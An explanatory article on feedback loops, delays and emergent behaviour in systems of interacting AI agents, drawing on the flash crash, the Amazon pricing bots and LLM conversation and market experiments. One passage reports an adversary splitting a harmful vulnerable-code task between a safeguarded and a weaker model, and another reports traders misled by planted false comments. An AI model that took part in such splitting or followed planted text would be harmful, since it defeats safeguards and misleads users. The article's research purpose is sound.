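# Feedback loops and emergent behaviour in systems of interacting AI agents

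## What makes a group of AI agents behave as one system?

A system of interacting AI agents is a group of AI programs that act on one another's outputs. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps with limited human direction. A program that receives a request to fix a bug, reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a single question is not. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, and acknowledge that it is not always clear which ones qualify.

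Groups of agents can behave in ways nobody designed. They can swing between too much activity and too little, enlarge a small error as they pass it along, settle on a shared habit, or produce more work than the people in charge can check. Markets, traffic and ant colonies show similar patterns, and much of the theory comes from studying them.

An invented software team serves as the example. Several coding agents write changes to a program and put them in a shared repository, which stores the product's files. A testing agent runs the program and reports faults. A repair agent reads the reports and writes fixes. Two people review the results and approve releases. The parts of this system are fairly ordinary. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, describe commercial coding agents that already work with repositories, test environments and background processes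 for long periods.

The agents in this team form one system because they are coupled, which means that one agent's output changes what another agent sees or can do. A fault report couples the testing agent to the repair agent. Two coding agents at different companies that share no files, messages or reviewers are not coupled, so an observer can study each one separately, however similar they are.

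### Stocks, delays and loops

A stock is a quantity that accumulates, and its flows are the rates at which it grows and shrinks. The software team has at least three stocks: changes waiting for approval, fault reports waiting for repair, and undiscovered faults in the program. The coding agents and the repair agent add to the waiting changes, and the two reviewers reduce them. A stock remains when its flows stop, so if every agent stopped at noon, the morning's unreviewed changes would still be waiting.

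A delay is the time between a change and the response to it. In the team, a test run might take twenty minutes, and a finished fix might wait until the next morning for a person to read it. If review misses a fault, it may go unnoticed until a customer runs into it weeks later. Meanwhile the agents keep working from old information, so a coding agent may build ten more changes on a faulty one before the report arrives. Such delays can make a correction overshoot.

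A feedback loop is a chain of effects in which a change in one part of a system comes back to affect that part. Suppose a bad batch of code changes adds faults to the program. The testing agent reports more faults, the repair agent writes more fixes, and the number of faults falls. The testing agent then reports fewer faults, and the repair agent writes fewer fixes. This is called a balancing loop because it counteracts the initial change.

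But some fixes introduce new faults, which lead to more reports, more fixes and then more new faults. This is a reinforcing loop, one that enlarges a change. It runs through the same agents and reports as the balancing loop, but it isn't in either agent's instructions. Whether the number of faults shrinks or grows depends on how many new ones the average fix introduces. That quantity is an example of loop gain, the factor by which one trip around a loop multiplies a small disturbance.

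Engineers often call balancing loops negative feedback and reinforcing loops positive feedback. These terms describe the direction of the effect, not whether it is desirable. A reinforcing loop can spread a good practice, and a balancing loop can keep a team performing poorly.

IEEE's *System Dynamics* describes system dynamics as a field organised around stocks, flows, feedback loops and time delays. The field provides a way to work out how these elements together produce growth, decline or oscillation. Queueing theory relates the load on a server with limited capacity, such as a pair of reviewers, to the time that work spends waiting for it.

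### Three channels of coupling

Direct messages are the most visible channel through which agents affect each other. When the testing agent sends a report to the repair agent, an engineer can see in the log which agent affected which, and can remove the coupling by blocking the message.

Agents can also affect one another through a shared environment, such as the repository, prices or a work queue, by changing something that others later read. In his 2005 taxonomy, *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm gives the example of ants that mark items of interest with a chemical trail, which other ants can follow without meeting them. In the software team, a coding agent might solve a problem in an awkward way, and other agents that find the file might copy it, taking it for the house style. Each copy makes the habit look more normal to the next agent that searches the repository. Fromm writes that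 this kind of indirect influence can take hold when agents make lasting local changes with wide effects, or when they act so nearly in step that their separate effects multiply.

Prices can couple agents very quickly. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes. Hammond and colleagues use it as their main historical example of a feedback loop among automated agents. Trading programs reacted to price movements, and their trades moved the prices that other programs were responding to. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs did not cause the crash but added to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. Hammond and colleagues also point out that programs with similar strategies may all sell at once in response to the same signal. They expect the danger to grow if a few AI models underlie many seemingly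 different agents.

The third channel runs through people. Two coding agents that never exchange a message or touch the same file are still coupled if the same two reviewers check their work. An hour spent reviewing one agent's long, tangled change delays the other agent's change by an hour. Both agents draw on the same review capacity, the hours of competent human attention available for checking agents' work in a given period. Reviewers also carry impressions from one piece of work to the next. They may read everything more strictly after a bad surprise from one agent, and less strictly after a month without problems.

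Fromm divides interaction into direct contact and contact through the environment. The human reviewer whom the agents share fits neither category well. The reviewer's attention could be counted as part of the environment, but unlike a file, it is used up when an agent takes it, and the reviewer can change standards in response to what agents submit.

### Emergent behaviour and its lookalikes

Emergent behaviour is a group pattern that arises from interaction and that nobody specified for any member, though researchers do not agree on a single definition. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether a pattern counts as emergent depends on what the observer knows about the process behind it. They compare a flock of starlings with a light show in which drones form a picture of a bird. Engineers, who look at the result, tend to call the drones a swarm,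 while biologists, who look at how it came about, tend not to.

Many definitions of emergent behaviour depend on surprise. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, describes it as unexpected behaviour that is hard to predict from the components. But behaviour stops being surprising once people learn to expect it. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, says that failures in complex systems are probably just unexpected rather than emergent, though he thinks it may still be useful to treat some of them as a separate kind. Defining emergent behaviour by what produces it avoids part of this problem. An engineer may foresee that repairs will lead to more repairs, but the pattern is still emergent if the interaction produces it and no one asked for it.

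Suppose that the pile of changes waiting for approval doubles within a week. Several quite different things could lie behind it.

One agent may have a fault. For example, if the testing agent files every report twice, the repair agent will write needless fixes, which will pile up. An engineer can find the fault by running the testing agent alone on a sample program, because the duplicate reports will appear there too.

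A group of agents may behave as it does because someone asked it to. A manager who tells the coding agents to split their work into smaller pieces will get more pieces. The drone show is another example, since its designers chose the picture. An experiment by Jones and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, is arguably another. In it, an adversary divides a harmful task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few. On one task, producing vulnerable code, either model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model had the combined ability, but a person planned the division of labour. Hammond and colleagues seem undecided about how to classify the case, since their text cites it as a mere accumulation but their overview table lists it under emergent agency.

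Or the pile may simply be the sum of what each agent writes, if the company has doubled the number of coding agents and each writes as many changes as before. Fromm excludes such quantities from emergent properties because they already make sense for a single member. His example is the average salary of a group. Pressure in a gas is different, since one particle has no pressure.

If none of these explanations holds, interaction is the likely cause. The number of agents is the same, each behaves as it did in its own tests, and the extra work comes from fixes that create new faults, which then need fixing. One way to check is to disconnect the agents without changing them. For example, if the repair agent's output goes to a separate copy of the program for a week and the growth in work stops, the loop was sustaining it. Often both kinds of cause are present, because a fault in one agent can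 start the problem and a loop can then enlarge it.

### A taxonomy of emergence, and its gaps

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) ask which kinds of emergence could harm a large part of society when AI agents interact. They use Fromm's classification, which sorts cases of emergence by the feedback they contain. The table lists their examples beside possible counterparts in the software team.

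| Type | Distinguishing feature | Example in Darius and colleagues | Counterpart in the software team |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple | No feedback from the whole to its parts | A mechanical watch; waves on water | A change moves from coding to testing to approval as planned |
| IIa, weak and stable | The group's state acts back on its members and steadies them | People correct false statements by language models, which keeps web text fit for training | A long list of open faults leads coding agents to stop adding features |
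| IIb, weak and unstable | The group's state acts back on its members and drives them further | Models train on uncorrected model output, and quality falls | The commoner a coding habit, the more agents copy it |
| III, multiple | Many loops at once, often with learning | Filter bubbles on social media | Agents copy a habit quickly and abandon it slowly as its faults pile up |
| IV, strong | Entirely new systems on several levels | Life and culture | None |

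Darius and colleagues conclude that Types II and III matter for interacting agents. They set Type I aside because it covers deterministic or passive parts, and they know of no multi-agent system that shows Type IV. The scheme is useful for its central distinction between a one-way chain of work and a group whose overall state in turn affects its members. It is less clear about several things that determine what a system will do.

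It classifies faults in technical systems as unintentional emergence, under Type I, and counts even a broken part in a watch as an emergent effect. This blurs the line between a defect in one component and a pattern of the group. Fromm's own version of Type I also includes chain reactions and cascades, in which one element triggers the next without any influence from the whole. An error passed from agent to agent in messages looks much like such a cascade, yet Darius and colleagues rule out Type I for interacting agents.

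For Fromm, negative (balancing) feedback produces stable forms and positive (reinforcing) feedback produces unstable ones. Darius and colleagues call a system stable when both kinds are present and unstable when only one is, so they would call a purely balancing loop unstable, while Fromm would call it stable. Both definitions depend on the direction of the feedback and leave out its strength and delay. A weak reinforcing loop may fade out, and a balancing loop that responds late may oscillate. The systems analyst Donella Meadows lists the length of delays, the strength of balancing loops and the gain of reinforcing loops as separate places to intervene in a system, which is a good reason to assess them separately in diagnosis too.

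The taxonomy offers little on the channels that couple agents. Darius and colleagues repeat Fromm's distinction between direct and indirect interaction, but say only that whether the form of interaction adds to the risk "depends probably on the domain", the system and its task. Their examples include people, most clearly those who keep web text accurate by correcting it. But that example sets no limit on how much text people can correct, even though a stabilising loop that depends on human readers can work only as fast as they read.

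### Destabilising dynamics and the limits of testing one agent

In a 2025 report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors in groups of advanced agents, including network effects, emergent agency and "destabilising dynamics". The last term covers the dangerous feedback loops and unpredictability that can result when systems adapt in response to one another.

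The definition behind it is more technical. Game theorists usually look for equilibria, states in which no participant gains by changing course alone. Hammond and colleagues instead treat the group as a dynamical system, a set of equations that govern how certain variables change over time. If the agents do not learn while they work, the variables are their actions and the state of their environment, and each agent's strategy, its rule for choosing actions, stays fixed. If the agents do learn, the strategies become variables as well. In either case the question becomes what path the group follows, including whether it ever settles. Besides feedback loops, the report lists four forms of trouble:

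- cycles, in which the group keeps returning through the same states;
- chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths;
- phase transitions, in which a small change in conditions brings an abrupt change in the group's behaviour;
- distributional shift, in which the actions of other agents create situations unlike those in which an agent trained.

Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns from rewards which actions work best, and its behaviour can depend on how many programs are learning together. Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learner reaches an optimal strategy under modest conditions. Several Q-learners with partly conflicting goals can cycle without ever settling, because each one's learning changes the problem that the others are trying to solve. A developer who tested one of them alone would see it reach an optimal strategy, so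 the test would not reveal the cycling.

The February 2025 report argues against relying on tests of single agents mainly because an agent can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm across a network. Small faults that are tolerable in one agent can compound through feedback, and inspecting that agent may not reveal the problem. The report adds that adversarial testing before release usually models a malicious human user and leaves out other agents. It describes AI systems as "developed and tested in isolation" even though they will soon interact.

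In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule that they move left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without this training. A test of either trained model against its own country's rule would have rewarded the behaviour that blocked the road. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the failure rate is little evidence of how often such clashes occur in practice, but the experiment shows that two agents can fail together even when each follows its training.

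The evidence for the wider claim is thinner. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on destabilising dynamics had used small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time. Testing agents together would help show how far the theory applies to such systems, but experiments with many copies of a large model are expensive and realistic test environments are hard to build. Agents from rival companies will also interact once deployed, so their developers would have to cooperate on tests while protecting commercial secrets.

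## When does a loop between agents amplify a disturbance?

Suppose the software team's program has 100 new faults, and the repair agent writes one fix for each. If the average fix removes its fault but creates 0.8 new ones, successive rounds of repairs leave 80 faults, then 64, then 51. The loop gain is 0.8, and the disturbance fades. If the average fix creates 1.2 new faults, the number grows to 120, then 144, then 173.

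Let d be the initial size of the disturbance and g the loop gain. Each trip around the loop multiplies the disturbance by g, so n trips turn d into gⁿ × d. Ignoring the sign of g, the disturbance grows if g is larger than 1, dies out if g is smaller than 1, and keeps its size if g is exactly 1.

A negative gain means that each response overshoots, so the error changes sign on every trip around the loop. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) examines a correction rule that can overshoot in this way, with language-model agents in the loop. In each round, the rule subtracts a fixed multiple of the current error from an estimate. If the multiple is 0.5, half the error remains. If it is 1.5, the gain is −0.5, so an estimate that is 8 too high becomes 4 too low, then 2 too high, then 1 too low. The error dies out for any multiple between 0 and 2, as long as the rule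 uses up-to-date information.

| Loop gain | Start | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 3 trips | After 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 619 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 11 |
| −0.8 | 100 | −80 | 64 | −51 | 11 |
| −1.2 | 100 | −120 | 144 | −173 | 619 |

A fading disturbance can still cause a lot of work. With a gain of 0.8, the original 100 faults lead to 100 + 80 + 64 + … fixes, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.8) = 500. At a gain of 0.9, the total is 1,000. A small decline in the quality of fixes can therefore double the repair agent's work while the loop remains stable.

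The gain of a whole loop is the product of the gains of its links, so changing the gain of any link changes the gain of the loop. If the testing agent finds only half of the new faults, each report leads to 0.4 further reports instead of 0.8. The list of reports then shrinks faster, but only because the missed faults go unreported and stay in the program.

### Two pricing programs on Amazon

In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs followed the multiplication rule almost to the dollar. The programs used fixed formulas and were far simpler than AI agents, so the arithmetic is easy to check. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

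Eisen watched the prices and worked out the pattern. Once a day the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The loop gain was the product of the two factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Each daily cycle thus raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, a price doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.2684 cycles, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 2.9 cycles, or just under three days.

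The peak price provides a check on this growth factor. Early in his observations, Eisen recorded a bordeebook price of $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles at a factor of 1.2684 would multiply that price by about 6.70, to roughly $23,698,700. The highest price he recorded was $23,698,655.93, about $44 less.

Each formula made sense for the seller that used it. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It could have won an order on its better customer ratings, then bought the book from profnath and kept the difference. Against a rival with a fixed price of $100, profnath's program would have settled at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. The growth factor of 1.2684 appears in neither program. With profnath's discount unchanged, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have sent prices upward.

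On the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Starting from $134.97, the two formulas would take about 51 daily cycles to bring the price back to its peak. After ten cycles the price would be only about $1,455, which a seller with thousands of listings could easily overlook. A starting price one dollar higher would lead to a peak about $176,000 higher over the same number of cycles.

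### What stops a growing loop

No real quantity can keep multiplying forever, and the simplest way to stop it is a limit. A maximum price in either bookseller's program would have held both prices near it, but Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check. At the limit, the gain falls to zero because a further push produces no further response, though the system may stay there.

Other loops stop when they use up something they need. The repair agent, for example, cannot write more fixes than its computing budget allows. The booksellers' loop had no such limit, because the programs could keep raising their prices without anyone buying the book. It had to be stopped from outside, and Eisen concludes that somebody eventually noticed.

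A loop can also speed up when a resource that was holding it back runs out. In the 2010 flash crash, that resource was other traders' willingness to buy. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Much of their account concerns the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

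At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, and other intermediaries were among the first buyers. Some traders bought E-minis and sold shares or index funds at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

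The 9% rule created a possible reinforcing loop, because the program's own sales added to the volume that set its pace. If buyers quickly resold the contracts, the volume rose further. The gain of this loop is 0.09 times the total number of contracts traded for each one the program sold, including the program's own sale. It would exceed 1 only if that total were more than about eleven. This calculation leaves out prices, but it shows how a rule that seems cautious in a quiet market can make a program sell faster when other traders are passing contracts among themselves.

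The intermediaries had little room to absorb the sale. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of individual trading accounts to follow them over four days. The intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day. With so few buyers left, a sale of a given size could move the price much further than it could that morning.

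At that moment the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08. In the stock market, however, many shares and funds kept falling after 2:45. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. These orders form a reinforcing loop, because a fall in price triggers sales that can push the price down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

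Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices during the crash in the same way as on the three days before. This relationship did change for the slower intermediaries they classed as market makers. The crash therefore shows that some automated traders can behave as usual even when the market is behaving abnormally. Researchers cannot tell from a single crash how much each loop contributed, because several ran at once.

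### Conversations between copies of a model

Language models can form a loop by talking to each other, since each reply becomes part of the text the other responds to. Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and reported the results in the model's May 2025 system card, a document that describes a model's behaviour and safety tests. The researchers gave the copies almost no direction beyond prompts such as "You have complete freedom".

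In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then began to thank each other lavishly and to use spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

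Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system tends to move toward from many starting points. The drift also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though those tests gave the model a particular task or role. When the copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually once they had discussed philosophy and exchanged thanks but before the spiritual stage.

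One possible explanation is that a small bias builds up over the conversation. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a blog post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the drift to an AI image generator repeatedly copying its own pictures, where a slight tendency in each copy adds up to a caricature. If each reply were 5% warmer than the one before, warmth would grow by a factor of 1.4 over seven turns and 4.3 over thirty. That would fit the effect of letting the copies of Claude stop early. But the 5% is invented, and Anthropic's word counts don't measure growth from one turn to the next.

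The direction of drift depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary of later experiments by Anthropic, also covers 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72% of conversations. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself, at about 50%, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was "performativity", at about 46%. Consciousness still led for Claude Opus 4, but at only about 35%. The earlier figure of 90–100% may be higher because it counts any conversation that turned to consciousness, not just those where it was the main topic.

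Drift can also settle instead of growing endlessly. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They measured distances between replies by converting them into lists of numbers that represent meaning and style. When copies of one model debated each other, their final replies landed in a region typical of that model, and their opinions did not simply become more extreme. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread of its own.

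When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way toward its partners' usual end points, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. How a model drifts in conversation with itself therefore only partly predicts what it will do with a different model.

Some conversations between agents lose all variety. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two different models started conversations from 50 opening sentences, and in 35 cases they were repeating each other within 25 turns. The loop removed differences between the speakers but sustained whatever phrase they had fallen into, so whether it amplifies or dampens depends on which quantity is measured.

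### Language-model traders in a shared market

Errors are easier to define in markets, because an experimenter can set an asset's true value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 at round 33 and fell to 90 at round 66. The traders were copies of a language model, mixed in varying proportions with programs that traded at random. The language-model traders saw recent prices, their own holdings and an imprecise signal of the true value.

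The language-model traders dampened pricing errors. For all three models tested, the average gap between price and true value shrank steadily as language models replaced random traders. Models that traded more strongly on a given gap left smaller errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ordered about 1.51 units per unit of gap and left an average error of about 1.33, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ordered about 1.15 and left an error of about 2.10. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell between the two.

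The gain rule suggests why stronger trading helped, and when it might not. In each round, the price moved by the average net order multiplied by the price impact, which is small in a market with many willing buyers and sellers and large in a thin one. If each trader orders λ units per unit of gap and the price impact is δ, one round leaves 1 − δλ of the gap. The table applies this formula to the strongest and weakest traders at two illustrative price impacts.

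| Trader | Order per unit of gap | Gain at price impact 0.5 | Gain at price impact 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 0.25 | −1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 0.43 | −0.73 |

In the deeper market, both models close the gap, Gemini faster than Sonnet. In the thin market, Sonnet overshoots but settles, while Gemini's corrections grow from round to round. The same strong response to errors could therefore stabilise a deep market and destabilise a thin one. The formula assumes that traders never run out of cash and always respond in proportion to the gap, and neither assumption holds for real language models.

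In a further experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. The market's average error grew as more language models took part, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Under neutral comments, every order the models placed had pushed the price toward its true value. With the false comments, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

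The false comments did not necessarily make the loop unstable. Traders who accept a lower estimate can still drive the price steadily toward the wrong target. A gain below 1 guarantees that a disturbance fades, but not that the system settles in a good state. Price volatility is separate from both stability and accuracy. It rose with the share of language models even under neutral comments, perhaps partly because a price that follows sudden jumps in value has to move more.

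Adding traders helps only if their errors differ. Suppose N traders make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is then

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part disappears as the number of traders grows, and the second remains. Ross and colleagues presented 64 trading situations to seven models and estimated the second part at 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. Models with higher general capability scores tended to depart from simple gap-based trading in more similar ways. The evidence for this is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would provide, because the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models.

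Other simulations suggest that the choice of model can decide whether a price bubble forms, so language-model traders have no single typical gain. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), markets of Llama 3.1 70B traders produced severe bubbles, while markets of the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the asset almost exactly at its true value. In several markets that combined two models, the results fell between those for each model alone.

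### When the gain itself changes

The basic rule assumes that a response stays proportional to its cause, but many responses do not. Suppose the repair agent creates 0.8 new faults per fix while fewer than 500 faults are open, but 1.2 once there are more, because the program is then messier. A batch of 400 faults will fade, while a batch of 600 will grow. The boundary at 500 is a tipping point, a value beyond which a small further change sends the system to a different lasting state.

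For small disturbances, the rule still applies at each step, using that step's gain. If the gain alternates between 2 and 0.4, a disturbance of 100 becomes 200, then 80, then 160, then 64. It fades because the product of the two gains is 0.8, even though their ordinary average is 1.2. Mathematicians therefore average the logarithms of the gains. The result is the Lyapunov exponent, which *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes as the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate. A positive value means that small differences grow.

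*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) estimated a similar rate for committees of language models. Five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds and stated their preferences among three options in each round. The researchers ran the same committee about 20 times, with the models' deliberate randomness turned off, and measured how far the runs drifted apart. The table converts the growth rates for one health policy question into gains.

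| Committee | Growth rate per round | Gain per round | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no assigned roles | 0.022 | 1.02 | 31 |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.054 | 1.06 | 13 |
| Several models, assigned roles | 0.052 | 1.05 | 13 |
| Several models, no assigned roles | 0.095 | 1.10 | 7 |

All four gains are slightly above 1, and in the steadiest committee a disturbance would take longer to double than the discussion lasts. The runs also differed from the start because commercial AI services are not perfectly repeatable. To separate that noise from real sensitivity, Shimao and colleagues ran a smaller model on their own hardware, where repeated runs were identical. When they rephrased or reformatted the question without changing its meaning, the discussions still drifted apart and often ended in different recommendations. Committees whose members judged once, without discussion,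 were often less sensitive to the wording.

Memory seems to be part of the loop. When the agents could see only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, the growth rate fell on all four questions tested. The researchers do not claim to have proved mathematical chaos. Preferences among three options can differ only so much, so their measure has an upper limit, and a fitted rate describes only a limited period of growth.

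Within a model's text, a disturbance may grow suddenly. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a slight change in its internal state may not change the next token. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes disturbances that shrank while two runs produced identical tokens, then jumped as soon as one token differed. The estimated growth rate was negative before the jump and positive after it, so an engineer who measured only the period before the jump would wrongly conclude that the disturbance was dying out.

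In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) tested whether a disturbance lasts by repeatedly feeding a model its own output and inserting foreign text partway through. When the model kept its full history, larger insertions were more likely to redirect the loop permanently. With limited memory, the disturbance often dropped out of the model's context. Even without an insertion, about 35% of paired runs from the same starting text ended in different groups of outputs. Estimating loop gain for such agents requires comparing disturbed runs with undisturbed ones, testing several sizes of disturbance, and matching the memory settings the agents will have in use.

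## Why can a late response make a stable system oscillate?

Someone steps into a shower, finds the water too cold and turns the tap toward hot. The pipe is still full of cold water, so the bather turns the tap further. When the hot water arrives, it is too hot, and the bather turns the tap back too far because the hot water still in the pipe has to run out first. The tap works properly and each turn suits the water the bather feels, but the temperature swings because the water takes time to travel through the pipe.

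Suppose the bather wants 38 °C and the tap is set to 30 °C. Every few seconds the bather feels the water and changes the setting by the full difference from 38 °C. If the water arrives immediately, one turn is enough. If it takes one interval to arrive, the settings run 30, 38, 46, 46, 38, 30 and then repeat indefinitely. If the bather corrects only half the difference each time, the settings run 30, 34, 38, 40, 40, 39, 38, and the swings die out.

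This is the correction rule from the discussion of loop gain, applied to old readings instead of current ones. Delay lowers the limit for a stable correction without reversing the direction of the balancing loop. The limit is twice the error with a current reading, one times the error with a reading one interval old, and about 0.62 times the error with a reading two intervals old.

### A model of late punishment

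*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) applies the idea to a population of agents and an institution that polices them, such as a content moderation platform or a financial supervisor. Each agent can take an action that brings a large reward but risks punishment. In the software team, an agent might skip the tests to finish a change sooner, at the risk of having the change rejected. The institution sets its strictness according to how common the action was some time ago.

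The model is a single equation:

dx/dt = x(t) (1 − x(t)) [a − C p(x(t − Δ))]

- x(t) is the fraction of agents that take the action at time t, and dx/dt is the rate at which this fraction changes.
- a is the net advantage, or how much more the action earns than the alternative before any punishment.
- C is what a punishment costs the agent.
- p is the probability of punishment, which rises with the fraction the institution sees.
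- Δ is the delay, so x(t − Δ) is the fraction as it stood Δ time units ago.

The term in square brackets is the average gain from taking the action. The action spreads while this gain is positive and becomes rarer while it is negative. The factor x(1 − x) comes from the replicator equation, a standard model from evolutionary biology in which more successful strategies become more common. This factor is largest when half the agents take the action, and it is zero when all or none do, because then no agent has a different strategy to copy.

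Itkin gives p the shape of an S:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_c)))

The probability of punishment is one half at the threshold x_c, and the sharpness k controls how steeply it rises there. With a threshold of 0.5 and k = 10, the probability rises from 27% to 73% as the fraction goes from 0.4 to 0.6. With k = 20, it rises from 12% to 88%, which is closer to an institution that switches between tolerance and a crackdown.

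The fraction stops changing when the brackets equal zero, which happens when p(x*) = a/C. At this equilibrium, x*, the expected punishment exactly cancels the advantage. Solving for x* gives

x* = x_c + (1/k) ln(a / (C − a))

For a steep curve, such a point exists if a is positive and smaller than C. If the punishment is smaller than the gain from the action, even certain punishment won't stop the action from spreading.

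To see whether the population returns to x* after a small disturbance, write x = x* + u, where u is the distance from equilibrium. Close to x*, the brackets are approximately −C p′(x*) u(t − Δ), where p′(x*) is the slope of the punishment curve at that point. The factor in front is approximately x*(1 − x*). Multiplying the two gives a much simpler equation:

du/dt = −b u(t − Δ), with b = C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*)

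The strength of the response, b, is the rate at which the system pushes back per unit of disturbance. If there is no delay, u shrinks as e^(−bt) and never crosses zero, however large b is. An institution that responds immediately therefore won't cause oscillation, no matter how strict it is. *Medium Entropy Reduction and Instability in Stochastic Systems with Distributed Delay* notes that first-order equations like this one generally cannot oscillate without a delay, but can with one.

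### The critical delay

Between disturbances that fade and disturbances that grow lies a wave that does neither. Finding that wave gives the limit of stability. Try u(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how quickly the wave repeats. The left side of the simple equation becomes −ω sin(ωt), and the right side becomes −b cos(ωt − ωΔ). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides first match when ωΔ = π/2 and ω = b. Together these give bΔ = π/2, or about 1.57. The equilibrium is stable if

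bΔ < π/2

and the critical delay is Δc = π/(2b).

At this limit, a full cycle lasts four times the delay, so the punishment lags the behaviour by a quarter of a cycle. The institution is still reacting to the earlier peak when the fraction has fallen back to equilibrium, so it punishes most harshly then and pushes the fraction down further. It then turns lenient in response to the trough, when the fraction has already recovered.

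For the S-shaped curve, the slope at equilibrium is k(a/C)(1 − a/C), so the response strength becomes

b = k a x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)

If the sharpness is 10, the net advantage is 0.5, the punishment cost is 1 and the equilibrium is at x* = 0.5, then b = 10 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. The critical delay is 1.571 / 0.625, or about 2.5 time units. In the table, one condition changes at a time and the threshold x_c stays at 0.5.

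| Change to the example | Response strength b | Critical delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Sharpness doubled to 20 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| Sharpness halved to 5 | 0.31 | 5.0 |
| Punishment ten times as costly | 0.78 | 2.0 |
| Agents adapt ten times as fast | 6.25 | 0.25 |

Doubling the sharpness halves the delay the system can tolerate. A tenfold increase in the cost of punishment has a much smaller effect, because the population settles at a lower fraction, about 0.21, where fewer agents are available to copy. The speed of the agents matters as much as anything the institution does, because a delay is long or short only relative to how quickly the agents change their behaviour.

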